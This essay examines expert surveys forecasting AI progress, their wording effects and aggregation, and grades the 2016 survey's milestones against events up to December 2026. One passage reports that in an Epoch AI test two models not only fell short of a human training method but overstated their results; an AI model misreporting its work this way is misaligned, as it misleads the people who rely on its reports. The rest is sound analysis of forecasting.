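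### The effect of wording

Besides the conflict between the HLMI and full automation forecasts, the survey had a second large wording effect, within the HLMI question itself. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year by which HLMI would be 50% likely, the median answer was 40 years away. When they asked how likely HLMI was within 40 years, the median answer was 30%. The sample was split at random, so if both halves held the same views, as expected, the second answer would have been 50%. Asking for the probability within a fixed number of years also gave later dates for nearly everything else.

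Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in earlier research on which version is more accurate, so they reasonably averaged the two. They handled the other conflict differently, reporting the answers about "every task" and "all occupations" as two separate forecasts, although they had no proof that people think more clearly about "every task". Pooling those answers would have put the survey's best-known date between 2061 and 2138, depending on the weights.

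In the fixed-years versions, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation. One possible cause of the gap is the order of the questions. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to estimate when four particular jobs would be automated and then name a job they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. The instructions also differed, as only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found a gap of more than sixty years in every round of the survey and wrote that they did not know what caused it.

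### Whether to trust the aggregate

Grace and colleagues knew that expertise doesn't guarantee good forecasts, and cited a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. Their case for optimism was that progress is often regular over long periods even when single breakthroughs are unpredictable. Computer hardware, solar energy and genomics had improved quite steadily, and so had AI's performance at games and image recognition. Researchers who know those trends might extend them sensibly. The average of many forecasts also tends to beat a randomly chosen one, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

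Errors cancel only if people make them independently, though. If most researchers at two conferences overlook the same thing, their average forecast will reflect the mistake, and a larger sample won't correct it. The wording effects are shared errors, since they moved whole groups of people in the same direction. The regional gap also means that at least one of two large groups of experts must have been badly wrong about the next few decades, and nothing in the survey indicates which.

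In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Grace writes that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and that readers should treat them as rough estimates. She thinks they are still worth collecting because governments have to act on some guess about AI anyway, and because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The second reason holds even if every date is wrong, as long as respondents meant what they wrote.

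### The surveys of 2019, 2022 and 2023

Later teams put almost the same questions to new samples of researchers.

| Survey | Replies | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 5% |
| 2019 | 524 | 2060 | not given | 2% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

The 2019 row isn't strictly comparable with the others. Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, which is an easier target than every task. They also combined the answers differently, taking the median of each of the two parameters of the gamma distributions fitted to individual answers, and left out many incomplete replies. With that method, the 2016 answers give 2058. The 2019 forecast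 is two years later than that, although the easier target should have made it earlier.

Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed the people who had answered in 2016 and matched 49 of them to their earlier forecasts. On the original definition, this group's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. The change wasn't statistically significant with so few people, but it provides no evidence that researchers expected faster progress.

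The large change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The date for HLMI had moved by a single year since 2016, and then it moved by 13 years in about fourteen months. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two conferences gave very similar answers to the rest, so the new sample doesn't explain the shift. The earlier stability was evidently no sign that researchers had good grounds for their dates. Full automation had meanwhile gone the other way, 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, before it dropped by 48. (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give 2136 as the 2016 survey's date, although the 122 years in the original paper would make it 2138.)

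The wording of the question still affected the answers in 2023. People put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away when they answered the fixed-probability version and 34 years away when they answered the fixed-years version. The headline year of 2047 lies between the two. Tom Adamczewski has released open code for trying other ways of combining the answers, along with the report announced in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

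The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, but the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median for an extremely good outcome had already fallen from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022. Over the same years, the share of respondents who wanted safety research to get more priority rose from about half to 70%.

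Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also asked about extinction directly. In 2023, 47% of those asked gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another group estimated the chance of this happening because people could not control AI systems, and 51% gave at least 10%. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it should have received lower estimates. The difference is small enough to be chance, but respondents don't seem to have considered the narrower outcome any less likely.

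Only 15% of the people invited in 2023 took part. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that many AI researchers aren't worried about the risks and may never have opened the survey. Grace's best reply, in the *FAQ*, is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or something similar. People with no special interest in the subject are unlikely to have joined to raise an alarm. She adds that graduates of Asian universities, who gave higher risks and earlier dates, were less likely than average to reply, so a more representative sample might look more worried. Her argument is a good answer to the concern that worried researchers were overrepresented, but it is less convincing about people who dislike such surveys. She could only guess how many of them there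 were from a dozen replies to a question about why people had declined.

### Newer evidence

Grace has since led a 2024 round. The subtitle of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarizes its results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Other kinds of forecast had already shifted to earlier dates than the 2023 survey's. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the central estimates for artificial general intelligence from prediction markets and from models based on trends in computing power fall in the 2030s, though their definitions are often easier to meet than HLMI.

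In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to question the same experts repeatedly. *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement that November, described three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer on its own. In the slow one, it is a useful assistant that doesn't transform much. The institute wrote that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

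A critic pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that the institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality, rather than how likely each scenario was. An expert who was certain that AI in 2030 would be a borderline case, and that the panel would split 23, 49 and 28, would give exactly these answers while seeing no chance that most panelists would pick the rapid scenario. The institute later corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Readers cannot work out from that figure how likely the experts think the scenario is.

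## How the forecasts compare with events up to December 2026

The 32 milestones in the 2016 survey are the best test of FHI's forecasts, because they are specific and the forecast dates for many of them have passed. Each was a narrow task, such as folding laundry. Grace and colleagues asked when each would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it in under a year if it chose to. In the aggregate forecast, 20 of the 32 had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, or by mid-2026.

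Researchers did not necessarily expect 20 successes, since a task with a 55% chance counts towards the 20 but often fails. Half of the respondents estimated how likely each task was within ten years. Their median answers, which AI Impacts published, add up to about 13.

### Two gradings from 2023

Levermore (2023) graded the milestones in February 2023, using the answers to the fixed-probability questions. Because "feasible" allows a lab a year to reach a milestone, he compared the milestones reached by then with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey. He estimated that the researchers had expected about 9 milestones, and judged that 10 had happened. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between probabilities and outcomes, was 0.21. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score got worse when Levermore lengthened every forecast by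 a factor of 1.5 (about 0.27) or shortened it by the same factor (0.29), so the researchers had the overall pace about right.

The researchers were less good at predicting which milestones would come first. A forecast of 28% for each of the 32 milestones, which also makes 9 in total, would have scored 0.22. Levermore acknowledges that this is partly due to his method. If the researchers gave a task a 10% chance by year three and 50% by year ten, he entered 10% for year five and a half, although they must have meant a higher probability for that date.

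The other grader, the writer Scott Alexander, counted 11 milestones as met in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Levermore's ten plus the high-school history essay. The two lists are not independent, because the graders had compared notes. Levermore had found no public example of a ChatGPT essay earning high marks, and a teacher had given two of its history essays 9 out of 20 or less. Changing that one verdict raises the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24, almost as bad as always saying 50%. A third judge, from AI Impacts, had at first doubted the verdicts on sorting and Python code, because the milestones restricted what the system could learn from.

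Alexander reported that six milestones had come earlier than predicted and six later, though the dates in his table seem to give seven or eight late ones. He called the accuracy "mind-boggling". His favorite example was the essay, which he said the experts had predicted for 2023, exactly the right year. That date comes from one question format. Respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of seven years, but those asked for the chance within ten years gave a median of only 25%. The combined forecast was 9.6 years, or 2026, which would make the essay three years early.

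Alexander then looked at the 2022 survey and lost most of his admiration. Its respondents expected a poker program good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although in his judgment one had existed since 2019. They forecast 2025 for two other tasks that AI had already achieved in 2021. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and, by his count, met five more milestones, which the respondents had placed between four and ten years away. The order in which they expected AI to achieve the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

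Between 2016 and 2022, the median predicted date moved three years later. It would not have moved if respondents had kept to fixed dates, and it would have moved six years if they had always said "about seven years from now". Alexander suspects that people choose a distance that sounds reasonable for a task of a given difficulty. That habit happened to produce good dates in 2016 but not in 2022. Some respondents may have read the tasks more strictly than the graders did, but this can't easily explain why the same kind of people gave later dates after six years of rapid progress.

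Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found a similar shift. Of 18 tasks they compared with the 2016 results, 15 had later dates in the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The launch of ChatGPT reversed only part of this shift. Between 2022 and 2023, dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 milestones and later for 11, and the average change was one year.

### The milestones after ten years

The 5 km race is the clearest success in robotics. The 2016 forecast was that a two-legged robot would beat the fastest human runners over that distance on city streets by about 2028. According to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026), a robot navigating by itself won the Beijing E-Town half-marathon in April 2026 in 50:26, compared with the human record of 57:20. It averaged just under 12 minutes for each 5 km, faster than any person has run that distance, so it would have won the shorter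 race too. Mukherjee recalls in *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (2026) that only six of 21 robots had finished a half-marathon in Beijing a year earlier.

A robot's running speed is weak evidence of how well it can work with its hands. In August 2026 a robot ran 100 meters in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record, but Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* adds that much work remains before such robots operate reliably in the real world. *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (Popa, 2026) reports that robot builders consider sprinting the easy part of the problem. Robots have folded laundry in demonstrations for years, but the laundry milestone requires them to fold it as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee, which is much harder. The LEGO milestone covers any set, however fiddly.

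In mathematics, by contrast, AI met one forecast about 25 years early. The 2016 forecast was that AI would take 33.8 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for undergraduates. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human scored 90.

The forecast for research mathematics was 43.4 years, or about 2059. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved within six months, a period of many AI results.

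But the milestone also requires a system to generate the theorems it proves, "routinely and autonomously". People had posed the local smoothing conjecture and the other famous problems long before, so those proofs alone don't show that the milestone is feasible in the survey's sense. It probably is, because proving such results is surely harder than thinking up a publishable theorem of ordinary interest, and a lab that wanted a system to do both could probably build one within a year.

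Several other milestones are hard to grade. Both graders thought in 2023 that AI still translated worse than an untrained bilingual person. Models have improved greatly since, so this milestone has probably been met, though it covers most types of text in most popular languages. Telephone banking is less certain, because it includes many unusual requests and the system must not annoy customers more than human staff do. Commonwealth Bank of Australia decided to cut 45 call-center jobs after introducing a voice bot, then reversed the decision in August 2025. This is evidence about only one bank's system, and a better lab might have succeeded.

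DeepMind's program AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of human StarCraft II players in 2019. It did not reliably beat the very best players, and it did not meet the milestone's requirement to play from video of the screen. Researchers expected AI to master Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult, before any other task. Few large labs have much reason to work on either game today, so it is hard to judge whether the tasks are "feasible", because a task may be feasible even if nobody bothers to finish it. The Top 40 song has a similar problem, since a song can be good enough for the chart and never reach it.

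The table gives the combined 2016 forecasts beside the 2022 medians that Alexander lists.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Position in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (untrained bilingual level) | 2024 | 2027 | Unclear, probably met | Not met in 2023: Levermore, Alexander |
| High-school history essay | 2026 | 2025 | Met by 2023 | Alexander |
| Simple Python code | 2024 | 2025 | Met by 2021 | Alexander |
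| Telephone banking | 2024 | 2027 | Unclear | Not met in 2023: Levermore, Alexander |
| StarCraft II from video | 2022 | 2025 | Unclear | Not met in 2023: Levermore, Alexander |
| Angry Birds | 2019 | 2024 | Unclear | Not met in 2023: Levermore, Alexander |
| Folding laundry | 2022 | 2027 | Unclear, probably not met | Live Science, on robots in general |
| Any LEGO set | 2024 | 2027 | Unclear, probably not met | Live Science, on robots in general |
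| 5 km robot race | 2028 | 2032 | Met in April 2026 | Xinhua |
| Top 40 song | 2027 | 2029 | Unclear | Not met in 2023: Levermore, Alexander |
| Putnam competition | 2050 | 2027 | Met in 2025 | DeepSeek |
| Publishable mathematics | 2059 | 2037 | Proofs met in 2026, own theorems unclear | OpenAI |

With the race and the Putnam competition added to Alexander's 11, at least 13 milestones had been met by mid-2026, about as many as the ten-year probabilities implied. The unclear cases could raise the total considerably. The 13 include nine of the 20 milestones that researchers thought more likely than not (45%) and four of the 12 they thought less likely (33%). The survey was therefore again better at predicting how many milestones would be met than which ones.

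Skills that depend on text, knowledge, code and mathematics tended to arrive earlier than forecast, while handling objects and playing games under special restrictions came later. Levermore noticed most of this in 2023. If Angry Birds is still beyond AI, it is seven years overdue, whereas the mathematics forecasts were too late by decades. A grader in 2023 couldn't have seen the mathematics errors, because the forecast dates were so far off that the forecasts didn't yet look wrong.

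Forecasters have continued to underestimate progress in software. One measure of that progress is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can finish 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that the record would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May.

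### Four occupations

The 2016 survey also asked when machines could do whole jobs better and more cheaply than people. The last two columns below show the results from the two question formats.

| Occupation | Combined 50% date | Median years to a 50% chance | Median chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 2027 | 10 | 50% |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | 13.5 | 30% |
| Surgeon | 2053 | 30 | 5% |
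| AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, by region | 50 | 0% |

Driverless trucks have carried freight on some Texas highways since 2025. Truck drivers also handle bad weather, unfamiliar yards and awkward loads, and automating all of that by 2027 looks unlikely. In shop sales, AI can handle conversation well, but robots are still bad at fetching and arranging goods. Nothing so far contradicts the forecast date for surgeons.

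The forecast for AI researchers looks much worse. Respondents who had studied in Europe expected their own job to be automated in 80 years, those who had studied in Asia in 109 and those who had studied in North America in almost 124. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and leading a quarter of the work under supervision is far from doing the whole job unaided.

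In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Both fell well short and overstated their results. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but did not fully solve the task.

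The researchers who gave a 0% chance of automation within ten years were right about the outcome. Their median forecast for twenty years, a 1% chance by 2036, now looks far too low. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that the forecast date for AI researchers was earlier in 2023 than in 2016, while the dates for the other three occupations were later. Both changes are consistent with what has happened since.

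### High-level machine intelligence

Two of the 10% dates for HLMI have passed, 2022 in Müller and Bostrom's survey and 2025 in the 2016 survey. The 2011 poll's 10% date is 2028. None of the 50% dates has arrived.

A missed 10% date is weak evidence against a forecast, because the forecaster gave a 90% chance that the event would not happen by then. If one forecaster gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025 and a sceptic gave it 1%, its absence favors the sceptic by only 1.1 to 1 (99% to 90%). Its arrival would have favored the first forecaster by 10 to 1. Two missed dates are hardly stronger evidence than one, since both groups were forecasting much the same event and could have made the same mistake.

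Present systems come closest to the 2011 definition, which covers virtually all cognitive tasks. They have shown scientific creativity in mathematics, but they failed Epoch AI's test, which is a cognitive task, and "virtually all" allows few such failures. Müller and Bostrom's definition covers most professions. Many of these, such as nursing and plumbing, require manual skill, so present systems probably don't meet this definition either. The 2016 definition covers every task, and robots are far from meeting it.

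AI's cognitive skills are so far ahead of its physical ones that it may meet the 2011 definition before it meets Müller and Bostrom's, even though the 2011 definition is worded more strictly.

### Builders, warning signs and research methods

The 2011 poll asked what kind of organization would build human-level AI first. Respondents gave most of their probability to industry, academia and the military or government, and Sandberg and Bostrom found no significant differences among those three. Companies now build the leading systems, so a better forecast would have put industry well ahead. However, one participant remarked that military AI draws on work in industry and academia, and a government could still take over a company's project before it reaches human level.

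Respondents also named signs that would make them expect human-level AI within five years. Of 22 suggestions, ten involved copying a brain in software or matching the intelligence of an animal such as a rat or an ape. AI developed by a different route and could prove theorems before anyone had emulated a mouse brain. One respondent's list included AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones. The results of 2026 arguably meet that condition, so by this standard the respondent would now expect human-level AI by about 2031. Another respondent chose an AI that is a human-level AI researcher, which has not yet appeared.

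In 2012–2013 Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to tick the research approaches that might contribute most to HLMI. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%, followed by integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from computational neuroscience, with 42.0% each. Artificial neural networks got 39.6%, faster hardware 37.3% and large datasets 35.5%. Today's leading systems are neural networks trained on enormous datasets with very fast hardware. Respondents ranked these three approaches fourth, fifth and sixth, although more than a third ticked each one and the gaps were small. The most-cited researchers were right not to favour whole brain emulation, which none of them ticked, compared with 46% of the AGI conference group.

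"No method will ever contribute" was the choice of 17.8% of respondents, although only 4.1% said that HLMI would never become 50% likely. Some people must have chosen that option without meaning it literally, and Müller and Bostrom attached little significance to the particular options.

### The disasters in the 2008 survey

Participants in the 2008 survey gave a median chance of 60% that a natural pandemic would kill at least a million people before 2100, and 98% that wars would kill a million in total. Both have very probably happened. The World Health Organization has recorded more than 7 million deaths from Covid-19 and estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded about 237,000 deaths from organized violence in 2022, and its annual figures since 2008 add up to well over a million.

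The origin of Covid-19 is still disputed. In 2025, an advisory group to the World Health Organization concluded that most of the available evidence pointed to spread from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident without data that China had not shared. An unmodified virus that escaped from a laboratory would not fit neatly into either of Sandberg and Bostrom's two pandemic categories. An engineered virus would belong in the category to which participants gave a 30% probability.

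These outcomes provide almost no test of the extinction estimates. Anyone who knew the history of the previous century could have predicted in 2008, with near certainty, that wars would kill a million people within 92 years. Participants gave natural pandemics a 60% chance of killing a million people and a 0.05% chance of causing extinction. Someone who put extinction at 0.5% or 0.005% could also have given 60% for a million deaths, and Covid-19 would have been equally consistent with all three extinction estimates. There has been no comparable event involving superintelligent AI, nanotechnology weapons or nuclear war, which made up much of the 19% total for extinction.
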